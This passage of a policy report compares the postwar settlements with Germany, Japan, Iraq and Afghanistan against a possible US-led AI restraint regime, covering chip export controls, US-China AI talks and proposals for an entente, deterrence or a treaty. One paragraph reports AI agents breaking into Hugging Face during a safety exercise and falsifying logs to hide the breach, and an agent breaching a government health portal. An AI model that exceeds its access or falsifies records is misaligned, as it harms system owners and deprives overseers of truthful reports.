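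Hashimoto co-wrote the more optimistic study, so he isn't a neutral reviewer, but his criticisms are good. The estimated increases are small, between half a percentage point and two points a year, so he would call the effect practically nil. A ten-year limit could also miss a benefit that lasts for generations, as it has in Germany and Japan.

Hashimoto's main worry is selection, because states overthrow governments they are already quarrelling with. Suppose that hostile pairs of states have a dispute in one decade out of five, that friendly pairs have one in one decade out of fifty, and that all regime changes happen between hostile pairs. Regime change would then appear to make disputes ten times as likely even if it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for hostility only as well as they can measure it, and Hashimoto thinks the control variables in this study predict conflict poorly.

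The two studies also address different questions. Lo and his colleagues consider only countries that had just fought each other, which is closer to the situation in 1919 and 1945. Their evidence that a new government helps is therefore more relevant here, but it does not show whether the population came to accept the terms.

### Peace outside, war inside

*The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) describes how an invader can end a country's threat to its neighbours and cause its collapse through the same actions. If the invader destroys the army and dismisses the old regime's officials, the state can no longer attack anyone, but it also cannot keep order, supply electricity or fight rebels. Under the compliance condition, such a state complies however little it values the settlement, because it has almost no chance of revising it successfully.

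Reiter reports that regime change after a war between states made civil war about eight times as likely, a finding from Peic and Reiter's *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*. They found that regime change practically never led to civil war unless it followed a war between states and the victor changed the country's institutions as well as its leader. Even then civil war was not inevitable, and they could not confirm that occupation troops made it more likely.

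Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, which uses two centuries of data, agrees about the danger but not about its source. He finds that regime change more than doubles the risk of civil war over the following ten years (The Page 99 Test, *Alexander B. Downes's Catastrophic Success*, 2022). The risk more than triples if the intervener installs only a new leader, usually a dictator, and rises less if it also builds institutions. In an earlier essay, *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* (Bunk), Downes wrote that more than 40 percent of affected countries had a civil war within ten years.

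Changing institutions is nearly a precondition for civil war in one study and reduces the risk in the other. The studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Downes includes the nineteenth century, when interveners often swapped one ruler for another in states with weak institutions. Peic and Reiter also looked only at the five years after each regime change. Until someone reconciles the two findings, it is safer to say that regime change raises the risk of civil war than to say which kind is worse.

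Downes and Monten's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* found that countries that underwent imposed regime change became, on average, little more democratic than similar countries that did not. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones. Democracy was more likely where the intervener organized elections and built institutions, but only if the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of democracy. It was also more likely where the intervener restored an earlier democracy, as the Allies did in France and the Netherlands.

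Peceny (2014), reviewing the academic article behind these findings in *Article Review 26*, thinks they may be too pessimistic. Across all 6,618 observations, building institutions had a strong positive association with democracy. The association became much weaker only when Downes and Monten compared countries that had experienced an intervention with similar countries that had not. Peceny agrees that this comparison is the fairer test, but notes that their 107 cases include only interventions that removed a leader by force. That excludes Bosnia and El Salvador, where outside powers pushed for political reform without deposing anyone. He suspects that adding such cases might help the argument for institution-building.

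West Germany and Japan had nearly all the advantages on Downes and Monten's list, which is a good reason not to expect the same results elsewhere. Those advantages do little to explain why Versailles failed, because Germany in 1919 had them too and had created a democracy without an occupier to impose it.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, supporters of the war often cited Germany and Japan. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, but his civilian superiors dismissed the estimate. About 150,000 soldiers went to a country of roughly 25 million people, or one for every 170. MacArthur began the occupation of Japan with a similar ratio, one for every 160. Shinseki was probably right that Iraq needed a larger force, even though that ratio had been enough in Japan.

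MacArthur abolished Japan's armed forces, but he could give orders to a government that still worked. Japanese ministries demobilized the men, and the emperor, who kept his throne, had told them to stop fighting. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator in Baghdad, barred senior members of the former ruling Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Several hundred thousand trained men went home, at first without pay, and many kept their weapons. Reiter thinks dismissing officials also disrupted water and electricity supplies, which helped the insurgents recruit.

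Edelstein predicted in 2004 that the occupation of Iraq would probably fail. Many Iraqis had never thought it necessary, they feared one another more than any outside enemy, and few believed that the Americans would permit a really independent government. By 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. Downes and Monten reported more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths in the first decade and very little democratic progress. Iraq had invaded two of its neighbours under Saddam Hussein, but in 2011 Reiter wrote that neither Iraq nor Afghanistan would attack its neighbours any time soon.

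The governments the Americans left behind in the two countries fared differently. In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, and much of the Iraqi army fled. The government in Baghdad survived. It had oil revenue of its own, and the Shia parties that ran it had millions of supporters who expected to suffer terribly if it fell. Iran and the United States sent help, and by the end of 2017 Iraq had recovered its cities.

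In Afghanistan, foreign donors paid for about three-quarters of public spending, and the government had no comparable base of support. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban, whom it had driven from power in 2001, to withdraw within fourteen months. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. Once the date was public, local commanders had good reason to make their own deals with the Taliban, who would still be there after the Americans left, and many did. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American soldiers left.

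## Whether AI restraint led by a dominant power could gain acceptance

An AI restraint regime would limit who may build or train advanced AI systems and include ways to check and enforce those limits. No such regime exists. The closest thing to one in late 2026 is American export controls on the chips needed to train the largest systems. These controls mainly target China, which has not lost a war to the United States and never agreed to them.

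People who want restraint fear that advanced AI could help small groups make weapons, give one government overwhelming power or escape human control. If they are right, rules restraining it would have to last for decades, including years when the country enforcing them was distracted or in decline. The peacemakers of 1919 and 1945 had a similar problem in making their settlements last.

The scholars who studied these settlements were not writing about AI, so applying their findings to it is this report's own inference. Published work on AI governance covers only parts of the argument. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposes explaining AI rules by power, interests and ideas, which are close to Hurd's three reasons for obeying a rule. But it sets out a research agenda and does not test it on earlier settlements.

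### Who would restrain whom

The United States is the obvious candidate to lead, because its companies design the best chips and train most of the strongest systems. How much it could demand would depend heavily on whom it wanted to restrain.

China has nuclear weapons and capable AI companies, and it controls minerals that American factories need. The United States can slow China down but cannot occupy or disarm it.

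Smaller states are easier to pressure. Malaysia and Singapore host large data centres full of American chips and would lose them if Washington cut off supplies. Some of these states might also gain from a regime. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can win influence by auditing and certifying for both, which would give them a reason to keep the rules going. But the paper also describes how these states benefit from delay and from keeping both powers uncertain, which is less helpful to a regime.

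A government can bind its own companies by law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorized private bodies be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their products. A company that valued this protection would follow the rules out of self-interest, which counts as acceptance here. The protection has value only if courts would otherwise hold developers liable.

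The postwar cases concern governments, so they say most about China and the smaller states.

### American chip controls and China's response

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with chips that fell just below the limits. A year later Washington tightened the rules to cover those chips too, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirement to the whole world, but in May, days before the extension was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

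The policy then changed direction several times. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) records that in April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and that in July Nvidia said it would resume sales. Beijing soon reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip but about 18 months behind the company's best. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the US government would take a quarter of the revenue.

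On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close the largest remaining gap in its chip export controls. Chinese companies had been legally renting American chips abroad, which supplied an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) sets out the new terms. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Washington may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

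It is hard to tell from all this what the United States wants. Reuters reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the same administration approved direct shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, about 1,200 times the new threshold for a single data centre. Officials disagree with one another, which partly explains the inconsistency.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had the means to retaliate. In December 2024 it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It suspended the ban only after Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on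 24 November, eight days after the new chip rule, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

China's restraint does not mean that it accepts the American chip controls. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, as saying that China was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted, and that "we do have many options". Xi also wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027. Chinese companies are building their own chips, which would make the controls irrelevant without anyone having to break them.

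### The dialogue announced in September

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 that their governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

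In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

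In November Bessent said the two sides would also share methods of testing AI systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this.

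None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They are closer to Cold War military hotlines than to a settlement. The chip controls do impose limits, but China had no part in writing them.

### Four proposals

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recommended that democracies form a coalition, or "entente", to get ahead in AI by developing it quickly and keeping chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its rivals would eventually do better by giving up the race and accepting the same bargain. This proposal is the closest to what Ikenberry and Kupchan call external inducement, in which threats and rewards change policy first and beliefs later.

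In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so the coalition could win the race to build it and still lose everything. A reviewer in Current Affairs objects to giving such power to the American military under its present leadership.

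Amodei's emphasis has since changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and its competitor OpenAI promised to do the same. The two essays do not strictly contradict each other, because a coalition with a long lead could slow down without losing it, but a coalition that has to stay ahead also has a constant reason not to slow down.

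*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that governments should make this threat explicit so that nobody tries. The threat would restrain the leader as much as anyone else. But it would work entirely through *q*, the chance of being stopped, and *L*, the loss that follows, and would give no one a reason to keep the rules after it had faded. It would also be dangerous, because the strategy's supporters expect AI to bring a sudden jump in strength. In Fearon's model of a rising and a declining state, the declining state has most reason to fight when it expects the other to make such a jump.

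The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate went into OpenAI's GPT-4. Owners of more than about 16 advanced AI chips, which the American rule counts in hundreds, would have to put them under monitoring. The treaty would also ban some research. MIRI's team admits that the political will for this does not exist. The treaty is the only one of the four proposals that would bind the two leading powers by the same written rules, so it is closer to a bargain between equals than to an imposed settlement.

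### The argument from the postwar cases

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that an AI restraint regime could take root as the settlements of 1945 did. Put together from the preceding comparison, it would run roughly as follows:

1. A government that at first keeps terms under pressure can later come to keep them willingly. Ikenberry and Kupchan published this claim, and West Germany and Japan are their best cases.
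2. This happens where the terms bring protection and prosperity that revision would put at risk, and where the leading power accepts some limits on itself. Edelstein and Ikenberry published parts of this. Joining the parts is an inference from the cases.
3. Enforcement has to last until those benefits have changed what the government wants. This too is an inference, from the compliance condition and from the failure of the 1920s.
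4. The leading power in AI could supply similar benefits, accept similar limits and keep enforcing for long enough. This is also an inference, and there is no direct evidence for it.

If all four hold, an AI restraint regime that began under American pressure could eventually survive without it.

The first premise is the safest, but it establishes only that the change can happen. Forty years of pressure in Eastern Europe produced very little acceptance. Edelstein's figures show that the second premise rests on a handful of countries in one decade. The fourth is the most doubtful because it depends on reproducing the conditions of 1945 without the war that created them.

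Improving the terms offered to a state may also do less to secure compliance with AI restraint, because the gains from breaking the rules could be much larger. Under the compliance condition, a state complies if it puts the chance of being stopped at (*V* − *s*)/(*V* + *L*) or higher. In the German example, with *V* = 100, *s* = 40 and *L* = 50, the required probability was 0.4, and raising *s*, the value of life under the rules, to 70 halved it. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance might put *V*, the value of successfully breaking the rules, at 1,000. The required probability would then be 960/1,050, or 0.91, and raising *s* from 40 to 70 would lower it only to 0.89.

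Lowering *V* would work far better. Suppose the same government came to believe that a system powerful enough to bring dominance had an even chance of escaping its control, with a loss of 900 if it did. Success would then be worth 50 on average (half of 1,000 minus half of 900), and the required probability would fall to 10/100, or 0.1. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that in AI, unlike in postwar Germany, leaders' beliefs about the danger would matter more than anything the leading power could pay them.

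### What could replace the conditions of 1945

In 1945 the shared threat was the Soviet Union. The nearest substitute now is AI that nobody controls, or that terrorists or criminals have obtained. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent wants the US-China talks to cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The danger is already real. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

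But OpenAI is an American company, so from Beijing's perspective, the country offering to organize protection against runaway AI is also the one most likely to produce it. Edelstein's closest parallel is the Soviet zone of Austria, where the occupier was the main threat to the inhabitants and the occupation failed. The parallel would weaken if a Chinese system caused a comparable incident, because each government would then have reason to fear the other's laboratories as well as its own.

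West Germany and Japan also received a promise of protection against a third country. Under an AI regime, the restrained states would mainly need protection against the leader, which could use its remaining advantage to spy on them or coerce them. China can rely partly on its nuclear weapons for this protection, unless it thinks American AI might one day find and disable them. Without inspection, China would have little reason to trust a promise not to try. American allies are better placed because they already depend on the United States for defence, so an AI regime would add only one more kind of dependence.

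Shared benefits look easier to supply, but the H200 shows how little they may achieve. Washington offered China a good chip and approved sales of a very large number of them, but Beijing told companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Bessent himself spoke of a "paucity of orders". Beijing's response was reasonable given how often American policy had changed since 2022. Germans likewise could not count on the loans of the 1920s from one year to the next. Access to chips or models could win over a recipient only if it believed the access would continue for as long as it kept the rules. A treaty or a jointly owned facility might provide that assurance, but a licence that officials review case by case cannot.

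The settlement in West Germany gained defenders as people came to owe it their jobs, pensions and export markets. American chip controls have mostly had the opposite effect in China. Chinese companies that rent or buy American chips would benefit from a deal, but the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, so they do best if the dispute continues. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned in September 2025 that American restrictions and Chinese policy together would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, who were only "nanoseconds behind us". Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, but he was probably right about the incentives. The balance may be different in Malaysia, where data centre operators need American supplies. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

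Beijing most often mentions the last condition, that the rules also bind the leader. Its foreign ministry asks for "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and a central role for the United Nations. The present rules give the ministry grounds for complaint, though it would say the same in any dispute. The November regulation exempts qualifying American companies from the new requirements in five countries, and no American law caps the size of the systems they may train. German governments had similar grounds after 1919, when the Allies did not follow them in disarming.

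### Nobody has been defeated

Defeat in 1945 discredited the old leaders of Germany and Japan and put the occupiers in control of public life. China's leaders have suffered nothing similar. They could describe any American terms on AI as an attempt to hold China back, and Chinese newspapers would repeat the claim.

Ikenberry and Kupchan offer a partial reply, because in their theory, crises as well as wars can discredit old ideas. A disaster caused by AI might persuade governments that the race was a mistake. But it would not necessarily help the leading power. If an American system caused the disaster, American leaders would be discredited, and other states would be less inclined to accept American rules. A disaster might well produce restraint, but probably through negotiation, as in MIRI's draft.

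The theory also doesn't help much with a peer. China trails the United States in AI but, as McGuire told a panel, it is close enough to believe that it can catch up. It would therefore see a proposal to stop now as a request to stay behind. The United States worries that if it slows down, China will promise to do the same and then keep going. France and Germany had the same commitment problem after 1919, except that each side now has reason to fear becoming the weaker one. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, American pressure could work for some time, but he said this while defending his own government's policy.

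AI restraint would have less time to gain acceptance than the postwar settlement did. West Germans took about twenty years to accept the loss of the eastern territories. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI models went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A regime that needed a generation to gain acceptance would have to survive the arrival of several technologies its designers had not foreseen.

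### A leader that may not restrain itself

The United States failed to ratify the Treaty of Versailles in 1920, even though its own president had largely designed it. It could easily fail to ratify an AI treaty too, since two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. The present administration is not seeking such a treaty. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese systems, and VOA reports that Trump does not want to share that lead.

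Companies in the leading country also have money at stake. The controls cost Nvidia sales, and other companies would lose more from a limit on the systems they may train. When Huang resigned in November over his alleged links to a suspected Chinese spy, Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back. The Straits Times notes that this restored to his post a leading American advocate of selling advanced chips to China. The groups that gain from a regime therefore need to be strong in the leading country too.

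Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint holds that a dominant state gains by binding itself, but the argument depends on that state expecting its lead to shrink. In 1945 American leaders could assume that Europe and Japan would recover and that the American share of world power would fall. A government that expects AI to make its lead permanent has no such reason to give anything up. To accept restraint, its officials would have to doubt that the lead will last or that they can control what they are building.

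The second doubt seems more likely to influence them, since the incidents of 2026 involved American systems. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, called for a slowdown two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But a pledge by two companies to admit evaluators does not bind their government or other companies.

### Whether anyone could detect evasion

Chips are in some ways easier to control than rifles. Very few factories can make the best chips, and thousands of those chips running together use as much electricity as a town. The Allies had no similar bottleneck to monitor in 1919.

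Germany did much of its forbidden work in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. Chinese companies similarly rented computing capacity in Malaysia, though this was legal until November. Before the rule changed, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggling. Mint reports that the United States is also sending export-control officers to its embassies. These officers have no right to enter a data centre in China, whereas General Nollet's inspectors could at least demand entry to any barracks in Germany.

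The larger difficulty is that a limit on hardware weakens as software improves. Ball estimates that AI software becomes around 400 percent more efficient each year. If that means the same chips can do five times as much, a task that needs 750 chips today would need 150 in a year and 30 in two. Enforcers would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary businesses, or stop people from improving the software. MIRI's draft takes the second course by banning some research, but it would be very hard to check what researchers are thinking about. The Versailles inspectors faced a similar problem with Seeckt's officers, whose training they could not take away.

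Tran argues that even full access to a model may not reveal how it produces its answers, so regulators have to rely on audits and certificates instead. Whether each side trusts the auditors therefore matters more.

Inspectors would not have to find every violation for an AI regime to work. Burns and Urquidi concluded that secret rearmament added little to German strength before 1933, and small violations of an AI regime might be equally harmless as long as dangerous systems still need enormous data centres. If those systems come to need only a few hundred chips, violations will become harder to stop each year, and the regime will survive only if governments have stopped wanting to break it by then.

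### Britain and France as a model

Britain and France after 1945 look like a better model for AI restraint led by a dominant power than Germany and Japan. The United States had not defeated them, and they kept their own governments and armies. It won them over with money, protection and compromises of its own. Any country leading an AI regime would have to win support in much the same way.

The model fits American allies fairly well. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that chip factories need, agreed to restrict sales of them to China after American pressure. Their companies lost business, but both governments depend on the United States for their security and share some of its suspicions of China.

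The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In 1946 Congress stopped American scientists from sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. Britain decided to build its own and tested it in October 1952. France tested one in 1960. Both countries relied on American money and protection in these years and went along with American policy on much else, but neither would give up a technology it thought essential to being a great power. It is hard to see why China would accept American-led limits on AI when Washington's closest allies refused to give up the bomb.

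Britain later accepted much more dependence on the United States. In 1958 the United States resumed cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons, and from the 1960s British submarines carried American missiles. The Americans gained more influence over the British arsenal by sharing than they had by refusing. A similar arrangement might work with allies that want advanced AI, if the leading power gave them access to its systems in return for common safety rules. Offering a rival the same access would be reckless, for the reasons that led Washington to impose chip controls.

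Neither pair of countries, then, is a close precedent for China. The arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed from 1972 may be a closer one, since each side limited its weapons because the other did and used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. Those treaties rested on self-interest and did not require the two governments to admire each other.

### Coercion and legitimacy

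A common objection to AI restraint led by a dominant power is that people will never regard a rule forced on them as rightful. Some of the literature on AI leans towards this view. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI rules must be accepted as legitimate, or they risk being merely formal or symbolic and changing nobody's behaviour. They recommend developing the rules through international coordination and involving many interested groups from the start.

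A settlement imposed by coercion can still gain legitimacy later. Most Japanese came to defend Article 9, and West Germans took growing pride in their political institutions, although both began under military occupation.

The settlements imposed on Eastern Europe and at Versailles did not gain acceptance. In Eastern Europe the coercion lasted as long as the order did, and at Versailles the victors applied a rule to Germany that they did not go on to apply to themselves. West Germans and Japanese soon had elected governments that could argue with the Americans and sometimes win. Whether the people under a rule later get a real say in how it works seems to matter more than whether the rule began in coercion. This is an inference from four or five cases, and the successful ones were also the richest.

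China's position in 2026 is mixed. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's condemnation of the November rule. A month earlier, China had proposed its own controls on AI exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies could export only with a licence or not at all, including software that writes malicious code and adapts to avoid detection. China evidently accepts that a state may control exports of dangerous AI, but it denies that the United States may decide what China can have. Copying a rival's methods is also a good way to gain bargaining power, so the proposal is weak evidence of what China believes.

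The understanding about keeping people in charge of military decisions came about without visible coercion. Xi had his own reasons to want it, and told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So far neither country has had to give anything up to follow the principle. It would test acceptance if one of them saw a military advantage in letting a machine decide and held back, but at present the other would have no way of knowing that it had.
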